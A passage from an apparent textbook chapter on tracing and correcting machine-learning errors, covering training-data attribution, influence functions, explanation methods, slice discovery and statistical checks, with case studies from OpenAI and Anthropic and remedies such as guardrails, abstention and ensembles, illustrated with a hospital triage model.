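Bing's model consisted of decision trees, for which no such formula exists, so Cadamuro and colleagues ranked training examples by their similarity to the misjudged case. They compared similarity measures on a model that predicted whether flights would be more than 15 minutes late, trained on 500,000 flights and tested on 100,000. To correct a wrong prediction, they changed up to a set number of training labels, from 10 to 100, and ran several hundred trials at each limit. Measures based on the paths that two flights took through the trees often reduced the error several times as much as comparing the flights' features did, but this advantage shrank when more changes were allowed.

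Retraining with the changed labels did not significantly affect the model's overall performance. The experiment shows that the method finds labels that can change a prediction, but it could not test whether the method finds mistakes, because nobody had planted wrong labels in the flight data.

### Using answers that experts have checked

In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) add a requirement that solves the problem in the regression example. Their method, DUTI, starts from a few trusted examples whose labels experts have verified. It looks for the smallest changes to the training labels such that a model retrained on the altered labels correctly predicts both those labels and the trusted ones.

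Suppose the point $x=2$, $y=2$ is a trusted example and the training labels are 7, 2 and 3. Changing the third label to 1 gives a line with a slope of 1, which predicts 1, 2 and 3 at the training inputs. This line fits the trusted example but not the altered labels 7, 2 and 1, so the change fails. Only the labels 1, 2 and 3 pass both tests, so DUTI would change the first label from 7 to 1.

Real data are too noisy for an exact match, so in practice DUTI minimises

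$$L_{\text{trusted}}(\delta)+L_{\text{training}}(\delta)+\gamma\,\overline{|\delta|}$$

Here $\delta$ is the list of label changes, and both losses are those of a model retrained with these changes. The first is its average loss on the trusted examples, weighted by how confident the experts are in each, and the second is its average loss on the training examples with their changed labels. The last term is the average size of a change, multiplied by a number $\gamma$ that does the same job as $\lambda$ above. (For classification, a similar formula shifts probability from one class to another.)

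In one test, Zhang and colleagues took 100 points scattered around a wave-shaped curve and flipped one peak, which contained 24 of them. They supplied three trusted points near one side of the peak. DUTI flagged wrong labels throughout the peak, while two simpler methods flagged only those close to the trusted points and missed half. In a test with 400 handwritten digits, 133 of them mislabeled, DUTI proposed the right label for more than half of the mislabeled digits in fewer than 200 attempts.

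The researchers had to simulate the mistakes because no public collection of real ones existed. In their experiments, between a fifth and a third of the training labels were wrong, far more than one would expect in a well-kept hospital database. DUTI was also limited to a few thousand training examples because each step of its search effectively retrains the model.

Zhang and colleagues describe three situations in which a model gets a trusted example wrong even though every training label is correct. The model may be too simple for the true pattern, the training data may contain too few similar cases, or the classes may overlap and a very flexible model may have fitted the noise. DUTI flags correct labels in all three situations. If the triage developers find no errors in the flagged records, they should look for causes like these.

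### Several wrong labels at once

Testing labels one at a time fails when several wrong labels cause an error together. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which a classifier mistakes a car for an animal because a faulty script labelled all five cars in the training data as animals. Correcting only one of the five labels does not fix the mistake.

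They compare this to an election that A wins by 56 votes to 45. No single vote decided the result, but any of the 56 could have been decisive if other people had voted differently. Their tool, Psi, scores each training label by its probability of sufficiency:

$$PS(Y_i)=\Pr\big(X_{[Y_i\leftarrow y_i]}=x\;\big|\;X\neq x,\;Y_i\neq y_i\big)$$

Here $x$ is the wrong output and $y_i$ is the actual label of example $i$. Psi is the probability that restoring the actual label would produce the error, given hypothetical training data in which example $i$ has a different label and the error does not occur. In the election, if every other vote were a coin toss, each of A's voters would score about 15 per cent.

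Psi assumes that few labels are wrong and gives most weight to versions of the dataset close to the real one, rather than choosing labels at random. It estimates the effect of changed labels from figures recorded during one training run, which avoids retraining for every version.

Chakarov and colleagues tested Psi by corrupting a tenth of the labels in several data sets. They labelled every film review containing a certain word as negative, and in census data they labelled everyone in one demographic group as having a high income. With logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, 58 per cent of the labels that Psi returned for the reviews were wrong, and 70 per cent for the census, compared with 10 per cent for labels picked at random. With decision trees, all the labels it returned for both data sets were wrong.

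Random mistakes were harder to find. On one artificial data set, 93 per cent of the labels returned as suspect were wrong with logistic regression and 38 per cent with decision trees, but on another the figures were 11 and 18 per cent. Chakarov and colleagues explain that the random mistakes had hardly changed the classifiers, so there were few new errors to trace.

### Estimating the effect of removing an example

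Investigators can also ask what a model would have predicted if a training example had been missing. Answering this directly for a million examples would take a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the answers from a single trained model, with a technique from statistics:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

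The left-hand side is the change in the loss on a test case from removing training example $z$ and retraining. On the right, each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ measures how the loss on one example changes with the parameters. The Hessian $H$ measures the curvature of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. If the result is negative, removing $z$ would reduce the loss, so $z$ contributed to the error.

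The regression model with the labels 7, 2 and 3 predicts 2.86 at $x=2$. The table compares the estimated effect of removing each example with the result of retraining.

| Example removed | Estimated prediction at $x=2$ | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First (wrong label) | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Second | 3.10 | 3.20 |
| Third | 3.41 | 4.40 |

The estimates correctly identify the first example as the only one whose removal would help. Its gradient is large because its label is far from the fitted line. An unusual patient with a correct label would also have a large gradient, so a high influence score does not prove that a label is wrong. The estimate for the third example is poor because the formula assumes that each example has only a small effect on the fit, which is more realistic with 50,000 examples than with three.

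Koh and Liang tested the method on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They took a digit that a logistic regression model had misclassified and retrained the model repeatedly, leaving out one of the 500 most influential training images each time. The method's estimates of how the loss on that digit would change closely matched the actual changes.

For neural networks, the formula's estimate often differs from the result of retraining. The formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is usually false for a network. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the discrepancy into five parts and find that three account for most of it. First, retraining starts from new random parameters, whereas the formula describes a small move from the existing ones. Second, a term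 added to make the calculation possible also keeps the parameters close to their old values. Third, developers usually stop training early, so some of the change in the parameters comes from continuing the training.

Bae and colleagues found that the estimates closely match how the existing model would change if one example lost its weight while the model's predictions otherwise stayed much the same. They argue that influence functions accurately estimate this change, rather than the effect of retraining without the example. This defence is reasonable if the triage developers want to know what shaped the model that failed. If they want to know whether a new model trained without a certain record would recognise the heart attack, they have to train one.

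### Attribution in large language models

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries, far too many to store. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to avoid this problem, such as approximating the Hessian, compressing the gradients or following the model through its training. The simplest methods, which *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) calls first-order, leave out the Hessian and find training examples whose gradients are similar to the output's gradient.

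Researchers test these methods either by retraining the model on parts of the data or by checking whether the methods rank known supporting examples first. Retraining a large model repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so many researchers rely on the second test, even though an example can be on the right subject without having affected the output.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) made the retrieval test stricter by retraining models. They trained small language models with and without all the sentences they could find that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They then examined only the test items that a model got right with those sentences and wrong without them, and counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences showed the pattern or supported the fact.

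For the largest model, the best method's share of relevant sentences reached 86 per cent for the rule that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", but no more than 30 per cent for the choice between "himself" and "herself". For facts such as the capital of Poland, it was at most 35 per cent with general text and 26 per cent with Wikipedia. The K-FAC method, which keeps more of the Hessian's structure, did best on grammar, while TrackStar, which uses a cruder approximation, did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

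A keyword search found every sentence with "himself" or "herself", but did no better than the best attribution method on anything else. It did poorly on facts partly because the test compared a right answer with a wrong one, which left only the name of the answer to search for. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact. Another 2025 study, by Ruis and colleagues, used models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

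Attribution may have worked even when few of the retrieved sentences state the whole fact. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. A model may in fact learn from such partial matches which answers are likely. Other results look like side effects of the method, such as the 22 per cent that were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because the researchers had adjusted the scores in a way that favours short texts.

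These models were tiny by current standards, and they had learned the test items correctly, so the experiment does not show how well attribution would trace a severe error. Sindlinger and colleagues got their main results by subtracting a sentence's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one, and for some patterns this subtraction was essential. An investigator who already knows of an error has an advantage, because they can make the same comparison. The hospital's developers could compare influence on "call an ambulance" with influence on "rest and see a doctor on Monday".

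Even then, attribution could help explain only why the chatbot gives the bad advice once in 10,000 answers rather than once in a million. No training example explains why one patient got the advice and the next did not, because that depended on a random draw.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting training examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It measures how much the top-ranked examples affect the probability of a given output, and checks this measure by retraining without them. The examples selected by each attribution method had more effect than randomly chosen ones, which shows that the rankings contain real information, although a random baseline is easy to beat.

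Different methods can also trace the same error to different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A company could do this after a harmful error to defend a disputed data source, so a hospital or court should ask for results from more than one method.

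### When no few examples are responsible

Attribution always produces a ranking, even when no example matters much. Suppose 5,000 records of harmless chest pain each pushed the man's score equally far towards level 5. The top ten would account for 0.2 per cent of the total push, and tiny differences in the estimates would decide which ten they were. Removing them would almost certainly change nothing, but a developer who saw only those ten might think they had caused the error.

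Comparing the top scores with the total would reveal the problem, but not every method allows this. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, scaled all gradients to the same length, which stops a few extreme examples from dominating. The scores can then rank examples but no longer estimate how much removing an example would change the loss.

Adding up the effects of removing individual examples can also mislead. If the training data contain the same misleading record twice, removing either copy may change little because the other remains, while removing both corrects the error. An investigator who looked only at single removals would wrongly conclude that neither copy contributed to the error.

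If an error depends on the random seed, a list of influential examples applies only to the model that made the error. Suppose three in ten retrained models triage the man incorrectly, and the developers remove the most influential record and retrain once. The new model has a 70 per cent chance of triaging him correctly even if the record had nothing to do with the error.

Suppose that removing the record really cuts the failure rate from 30 to 10 per cent. Ten runs with the record would produce about three failures and ten runs without it about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developers would need roughly 60 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. Feldman and Zhang could measure such effects because they trained 2,000 models. Sindlinger and colleagues had the resources for only one seed for each amount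 of training data, which they list as a limitation.

Even when none of the listed examples is mislabeled, the list can help developers find the cause of an error. Cadamuro and colleagues propose that a very short list may mean the training data contain few similar cases, and that a list of examples people would not consider similar to the case may mean the model lacks an important feature. If the only influential record for the man with the heart attack were that of a patient with a pulled muscle, the developers should look for more records of heart attack patients like him. If the list were full of patients with sprained ankles and sore throats, they should check whether the model is receiving his electrocardiogram. Cadamuro and colleagues did not test either explanation.

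### What developers want from attribution

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment. None had heard of training data attribution. Those who only used a system had little interest in its training data, while those who built models said that faulty or missing data often caused their problems.

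The researchers then surveyed 31 developers, who investigated one wrong prediction by a bird-recognition app and one by a credit-scoring app. The developers could see up to ten relevant training examples and choose how the tool defined relevance. They asked for all ten in 64 per cent of their answers, and some might have wanted more than the limit allowed. Nobody asked for fewer than three. The developers explained that a group of examples gave them a better overview of the error, but that it had to be small enough to inspect.

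The developers did not agree on what should make a training example relevant. In 38 per cent of answers they wanted to know what would happen if they removed the example, in 39 per cent if they gave it more weight, and in 23 per cent if they changed its label. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. The choice often depended on what a developer already suspected. Someone who thought a label was wrong wanted to change it, and someone who thought the training images were too uniform wanted to collect more. Developers also wanted reliable results and assurance that changing the data would not alter the model's other behaviour.

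Their needs differ from what most attribution methods provide. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the requests and found that 26 concerned data missing from the training set, 11 concerned removing a group of examples, and none concerned removing a single example. The standard influence formula estimates the effect of removing a single example, and it can rank only examples that exist. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the examples with the most influence on a model so far may not be the best ones to train it on next. If the triage model missed the heart attack because of one correctly labelled pulled muscle, the developers should keep that record and add more records of heart attacks in similar patients.

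Some developers also wanted to trace several similar errors together, because a single wrong prediction may be only one instance of a wider problem.

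## Finding out whether an error belongs to a pattern

The developers know that the triage model gave one man with a heart attack a level 5, but not how many other patients it would get wrong for the same reason. If there are almost none, the hospital can keep using the model while the developers deal with his case. If it fails on most heart attack patients who come through the walk-in clinic, the hospital should stop using it there at once. Retraining with other random seeds shows whether the error depends on chance in training, but not which other patients it affects. To find those patients, the developers can start from the man's record and test progressively less similar ones, or look for something the model's other errors have in common.

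### Which parts of the input mattered

A feature explanation gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, software can show the scores as a heat map, also called a saliency map. One of the simplest methods calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the heat map of the man's electrocardiogram were brightest over a stretch of electrical noise, the developers would have reason to suspect that the noise caused the error.

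In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations of a model's predictions reveal faults they had planted. They distinguish three classes of fault. Data contamination is a defect in the training inputs or labels. Model contamination is a defect in the parameters, such as a programming mistake that resets some of them to random values. Test-time contamination is a defect in a new input, for example because it comes from a different source than the training data.

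The 15 explanation methods did best when the model relied on a misleading background. In the training images, every bird appeared in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model learned to tell sky from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy when no animal was present. Each method's heat maps closely matched the ones it produced for the background alone, with similarity scores from 0.78 to 0.98 (1 means identical). They matched less well with an ideal map that put all the weight on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

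Wrong labels were harder to detect from the heat maps. After the researchers flipped a tenth of the training labels, the heat map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as it did for a model that had learned the right label. With some methods, the heat maps also barely changed when the researchers reset a network's upper layers, so those maps can't show what the upper layers do. For inputs unlike the training data, the heat maps sometimes looked deceptively normal.

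Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the model's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Depending on the explanation method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for one trained on wrong labels. People rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because they could see its answers were wrong. Most said the heat maps for the model that relied on backgrounds did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They might have paid more attention to the heat maps in a field where they could not judge the answers themselves.

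An explanation also helps only if somebody reads it for a case that shows the fault. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, removed every negative film review containing the word "movie" from a training set. The resulting model correctly classified only 47.5 per cent of test reviews containing that word, no better than a coin toss. But fewer than 3.3 per cent of reviews were affected, so someone reading explanations for randomly chosen reviews would have to read about 90 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault. The triage developers have an advantage here because they already have a case that failed.

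### Changing one property at a time

The developers can test a suspicion by altering the man's record and running the model again. The results in this table are invented.

| Version of the record | Model's rating |
|---|---|
| Original | 5 |
| Age changed from 44 to 64 | 5 |
| Arrival by ambulance instead of on foot | 5 |
| List of medicines removed | 5 |
| Electrical noise filtered out of the electrocardiogram | 1 |

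Only the last change corrects the error, so the model would not have made it without the noise. The noise may not be the whole cause, because if the model fails only when noise and a slow pulse occur together, removing either one would correct the rating. A tester who started from a correctly rated patient and added one property at a time would miss this combination. Changing the failed record one property at a time can miss two properties that are each enough to cause the error, because the error remains when only one of them is changed. Removing training records one at a time has the same weakness. An altered record can also be so unlike a real one that the model's answer to it means little.

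The next step is to find real patients with the suspected property. In *Angler*, Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 people at Apple who work on machine learning for products. When they suspected a problem, these practitioners collected similar cases into a small test set, called a challenge set, to judge what kind of error they had, how common it was and how badly it would affect users. Their suspicions came from user reports, brainstorming with specialists, and comparing what users submitted with the training data.

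One practitioner showed an app to other people and discovered that its model always put images containing hands into the same class, often wrongly. Ordinary testing had missed this because hands were correlated with that class in both the training and test images. A challenge set drawn from the same source would have missed it too. The triage developers should therefore collect some of their cases from elsewhere, such as another hospital's walk-in clinic.

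Even a small challenge set can be informative about a severe error. Suppose the developers find 20 more patients with obvious heart attacks and the same noise in their recordings. If the model missed obvious heart attacks only once in 10,000, it would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of missing any of the 20, so even one miss would be strong evidence of a pattern. The first man does not count, because his case is the reason they chose this group. Getting all 20 right would be much weaker evidence against a pattern, because a model that missed 14 per cent of such patients would still have a 5 per cent chance of doing so.

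When checking is expensive, it is hard to choose which suspected patterns to check. Robertson and colleagues asked seven machine translation specialists to divide an imaginary budget for human translators among several challenge sets. Sets defined by a rule helped the specialists find specific failures, while sets grouped by topic made them think more about what users needed.

### Grouping errors automatically

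Developers who have no suspicion to test can let software look for one. This is called slice discovery, a slice being a group of inputs that share a property and on which the model errs more often than elsewhere. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires the average loss in the slice to exceed the overall average by more than a chosen margin $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(f(X),Y)\mid\text{slice}]>\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(f(X),Y)]+\epsilon$$

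The examples in a slice should also be similar enough that people can interpret the slice. The search uses test data because a neural network may make very few errors on its training examples.

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group test cases that the training data affected in similar ways. Their method, InfEmbed, builds on influence functions, which estimate how each training example affected each test case. With a million training examples, every test case would have a million such estimates, so InfEmbed compresses them into a short list of numbers (100 in most of the experiments), called an influence embedding:

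$$\mu(z)=\lambda^{-1/2}M^{\top}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss on case $z$, and $M$ and $\lambda$ come from an approximation of the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}\approx M\lambda^{-1}M^{\top}$. The dot product of a training example's embedding and a test case's embedding estimates the training example's influence on the test case.

For example, let three wrongly triaged patients have the embeddings (−3, 0), (−2.8, 0.2) and (0, −4), and let the training record of a pulled muscle have the embedding (2, 0.1). The record's influence on the three patients is −6, −5.58 and −0.4. A negative value means the record made the error worse, so it worsened the first two errors much more than the third.

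InfEmbed then applies K-means, a standard method for dividing points into $K$ groups. It assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. In the example, the first two patients would end up in the same group. A variant of InfEmbed keeps splitting groups until it finds slices that meet a rule, such as at least 25 cases and at most 40 per cent accuracy. The developers can then look up each slice's "opponents", the training examples that most increased the slice's total loss.

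Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on a benchmark of 1,235 models with planted faults. The table gives the share of the top ten cases in a discovered slice that belonged to the faulty group, first for InfEmbed and then for Domino, the best earlier method on this benchmark.

| Data | Too few examples | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
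| Medical images | 0.57 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.58 |
| Medical time series | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.90 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons, though usually about a third of its top ten cases were wrong. On a second benchmark, which used artificial images, it found 91 per cent of the planted weaknesses, while the best rival found 85 per cent. But its false discovery rate was 15 per cent, about twice the rival's 7 per cent, so the improvement is less clear than the paper suggests.

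In another experiment, the researchers added a mark to all the training X-rays of one age group and trained a model to estimate age from bones. They did this three times with different marks. Each time, the worst slice InfEmbed found was mostly unmarked test X-rays from that age group, and about 80 per cent of the slice's opponents were marked training images. On ImageNet, one slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. Its opponents all showed clock hands, which the model apparently confused with thin snakes, an error few people would have thought to look for.

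A model that sorted news stories by subject made 475 errors on 7,600 test stories. Nine slices, totalling 452 stories, had an accuracy of only 3 per cent and contained about 92 per cent of all the errors. This result is less impressive than it looks because the embedding depends on the true label, which tends to group wrong answers of the same kind together, apart from the right ones. In one slice, the model had classified 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they named a country. This doesn't show that the model fails on all business stories that name a country, since it may have classified many others correctly.

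In an experiment with users, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that people can wrongly conclude that a model does poorly on a whole category of images because most images in a slice fit that category. The model may do well on other images in the same category. Different users also formed different hypotheses from the same slice. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats automatically generated slices as a source of hypotheses, and tests a hypothesis by collecting all the examples that match it.

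Slice discovery also has trouble finding the errors that damage trust most. Wang and colleagues warn that the test data must already contain the kind of error the developers want to find. A single missed heart attack among 10,000 test patients could not form a slice of 25. The method would help only if the same cause also produced many ordinary errors, such as a sprain from the walk-in clinic rated 5 instead of 4.

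### Patterns that arise by chance

If the developers search through enough groups, they will find some with high error rates even when the errors have no pattern. Suppose they test 100 independent properties, none of them related to the model's errors, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They should expect to find about five false patterns, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99 per cent.

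Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS. It divides the test cases into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, it compares the error rates of cases with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels for a property among the cases at random, which breaks any real connection with the errors, and makes the comparison again. These shuffled versions are called decoys, and they show how large a difference chance can produce. With $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, the estimated share of false patterns above a threshold $\tau$ is

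$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{R(\tau)}$$

where $D(\tau)$ is the number of decoys with a difference of at least $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ the number of real properties. With 40 properties and 100 decoys, if five properties and two decoys reach 20 percentage points, the estimate is 0.4 × 2 / 5, or 16 per cent. JANUS allows 10 per cent, so it would need a higher threshold. Properties that pass must then show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction in the holdout set.

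The researchers first tried JANUS on 160 questions that required the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. The model was wrong 65 per cent of the time when getting from a project to its code took three lookups, and 7.5 per cent when it took one. The difference was 67 percentage points in the discovery set and 48 in the holdout set. The largest difference found in a search tends to shrink on new data, because chance helped to make it the largest. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five were versions of this one. It confirmed none on two public benchmarks.

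To count false alarms, Repantis and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the recorded errors, so that any pattern found would be false. In the audit with the most properties (41), JANUS selected at least one false pattern in 23.0 per cent of runs. Checking the patterns on held-out data reduced this to 8.5 per cent. With Benjamini–Hochberg, an older statistical correction, the rate was 4.6 per cent before the same check and 1.4 per cent after it, so the fresh data mattered more than the new method.

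Strict checks also miss real patterns. In simulations where one property raised the error rate by 10 percentage points, JANUS confirmed the pattern less than 4 per cent of the time. It reached about 80 per cent only when the increase was 36 to 47 points, depending on the audit. With only 115 to 160 questions per audit, "no confirmed pattern" was the likely result whether or not a moderate pattern existed.

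*GH-ESD* (2025) describes another test, designed for image models. It scores how strongly each input fits a hypothesis and keeps the hypothesis only if errors become steadily more likely as the score rises. By the same reasoning, if noise misleads the triage model, the model should make errors more often on very noisy recordings than on slightly noisy ones.

### How practitioners investigate failures

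Practitioners often skip such checks. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, gave 18 practitioners an imaginary model that recognises rooms for blind people and asked how they would decide whether it was ready for use. The researchers had planted several faults, such as training images in which every living room had a television and no other room did.

Most participants began with the confusion matrix, a table of how often a model mistakes each class for each of the others, and focused on the most frequent errors. Two experienced participants started with the rarest errors because they thought these were the most informative. Another participant would accept an error on a kind of bathroom that appears once in a million images. Accepting an error because it is rare is reasonable for an unusual bathroom, but it would also excuse a severe error like the missed heart attack.

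Participants had many hypotheses about what the model had learned, but only three tested them directly, for instance by covering part of an image and running the model again. Others changed the model or the data and checked whether the results improved. An improvement does not prove the hypothesis, because more data or a new training run can help for other reasons. Heat maps were almost the only research tool participants mentioned, and some would not use even those on a very accurate model. "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore," one said.

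The interviews lasted about an hour and concerned an imaginary case with little at stake, so these people may be more thorough at work.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

Developers of language models have published a few investigations in which they found the cause of a recurring behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit was harmless, but it puzzled OpenAI's staff.

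After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of the model's verbal habits. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release. When it rose again with GPT-5.4, they compared groups of answers. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in others.

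This did not yet reveal the cause, because the instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which alone might have produced the goblins. The decisive evidence came from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a reward score determines which kinds become more likely. OpenAI compared the scores of answers to the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them. Differences in what users asked could not explain this result, because the compared answers were to the same task.

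OpenAI has weaker evidence for why goblins also appeared in other answers. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, and goblins turned up in the data used to train GPT-5.5. Both facts are consistent with the habit spreading from Nerdy training. Training the same model again without that reward would have been a more direct test, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

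Sometimes errors depend on which machine ran the model, so examining the inputs will not reveal the pattern. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Another sent some requests for one model to the wrong type of server, 0.8 per cent of them at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Because the faults overlapped and affected different models and machines, the complaints looked random, and the company's usual tests had not detected the problem.

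The third fault sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. Engineers isolated it with a short program that gave wrong results on Google's specialised chips and right ones on ordinary processors, which showed that the fault was not in the model itself. The fault still appeared or disappeared depending on which calculations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on one model it might have affected, but withdrew the change there as a precaution. Grouping the bad answers by what users had asked would probably have revealed nothing, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

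## Correcting an error without causing new ones

The triage developers can deal with the missed heart attack by adding a rule outside the model, changing some of the model's parameters or training a new model. Larger changes can remove more errors, but they also put more of the model's correct answers at risk. Some remedies work only if the developers know what caused the error, so they are unavailable when an investigation has found nothing.

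### Rules and filters around the model

The simplest remedy is to leave the model unchanged and check its inputs or outputs. *Planning for Mistakes* calls such checks guardrails, which include limits on acceptable values, fixed answers for inputs that have caused trouble before, and lists of banned words. The hospital could assign level 1 to any patient for whom the electrocardiograph's built-in software warns of a heart attack, whatever the model's rating. The developers can add this rule without knowing why the model failed, as long as they can recognise the patients it must not miss.

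Suppose the model misses one in 10,000 obvious heart attacks and the warning software misses one in 20. If they fail independently, both will miss the same patient once in 200,000 heart attacks. But if electrical noise disrupts both, the rule will fail in the cases it was meant for. And if the software gives a false warning for 1 per cent of other patients, the rule will send about 100 in every 10,000 of them to the front of the queue unnecessarily.

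A guardrail can check the input instead, for example by prompting the nurse to redo a noisy recording. It can also check the consequences of an output. In the textbook's driverless train, a sensor triggers the brakes when the train leans dangerously in a curve, so no one has to judge whether the model chose the right speed. In either case the system needs a safe fallback, such as the nurse's own ranking.

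Rules are harder to write for a chatbot. "Rest and see a doctor on Monday" can be dangerous advice for someone with chest pain, but it contains no word that a rule could sensibly ban. A rule that shows an emergency number whenever someone types "chest pain" would miss the person who types "my chest feels tight". Developers can use a second model to filter the chatbot's answers, but then they have to find out which errors that model misses.

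### Abstention

A system abstains when it declines to answer or passes the case to a person. The usual method compares the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its most likely answer, with a threshold $\tau$. The model answers only if

$$\max_y P(y\mid x)\ge\tau$$

Coverage is the share of cases the model still answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers. These figures for 10,000 triage patients are invented.

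| Threshold | Coverage | Errors among the model's answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | 98% | 140 | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 60 | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 70% | 15 | 0.2% |

The first step is worthwhile because the model makes 60 fewer errors and the nurse rates only 200 patients herself. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 removes only 45 more errors and gives her another 2,000 patients to rate. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that people who get too many prompts stop paying attention to them, so she might make some of those 45 errors herself.

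Developers can use abstention without knowing the cause of an error, but it catches the error only if the model's confidence is low. If the model gave the man with the heart attack a level 5 with 99.8 per cent confidence, the mistake would be among the 15 errors that pass even the strictest threshold. This can happen even when the confidence scores are well calibrated, since predictions made with 99.8 per cent confidence should be wrong twice in 1,000 cases.

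The hospital could do better with a threshold that reflects severity. Suppose missing a heart attack does 10,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary check by the nurse. The model should then send the nurse any patient whose chance of a heart attack it puts above 1 in 10,000, even if it is nearly certain the patient is level 5. A 1 in 1,000 chance of level 1 would be enough to send the man to the nurse. But the rule depends on very small probabilities, which are hard to check, and a model misled by noise might put the chance of a heart attack at 1 in a million, which is below the threshold.

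Teaching a model to abstain can also make it withhold answers it used to get right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) treats each lost answer as a harm caused by the change. Its method keeps the original model and either gives that model's answer or abstains. It sets the threshold for abstaining according to how many correct answers would be lost on held-out images.

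### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually by averaging them or taking a vote. It works well for errors that depend on the random seed. If seven of the ten retrained triage models classify the man correctly, a majority vote will too.

Suppose each new model has a 30 per cent chance of failing on this patient. A majority vote of 11 models would fail about 8 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 would almost never fail. But if each model has a 60 per cent chance of failing, the vote of 11 would fail about 75 per cent of the time. Voting makes the majority's answer more consistent, so it helps only with patients whom most of the models get right. If all the models rely on the same electrical noise, voting will not correct the error.

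In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) averaged the outputs of 16 small image models that differed only in their random starting parameters. The error rate on ImageNet fell by only about one seventh, from 30.2 per cent for a single model to 26.1 per cent for the ensemble, and it soon levelled off as they added models. The ensemble also needed 16 times as much computation as a single model.

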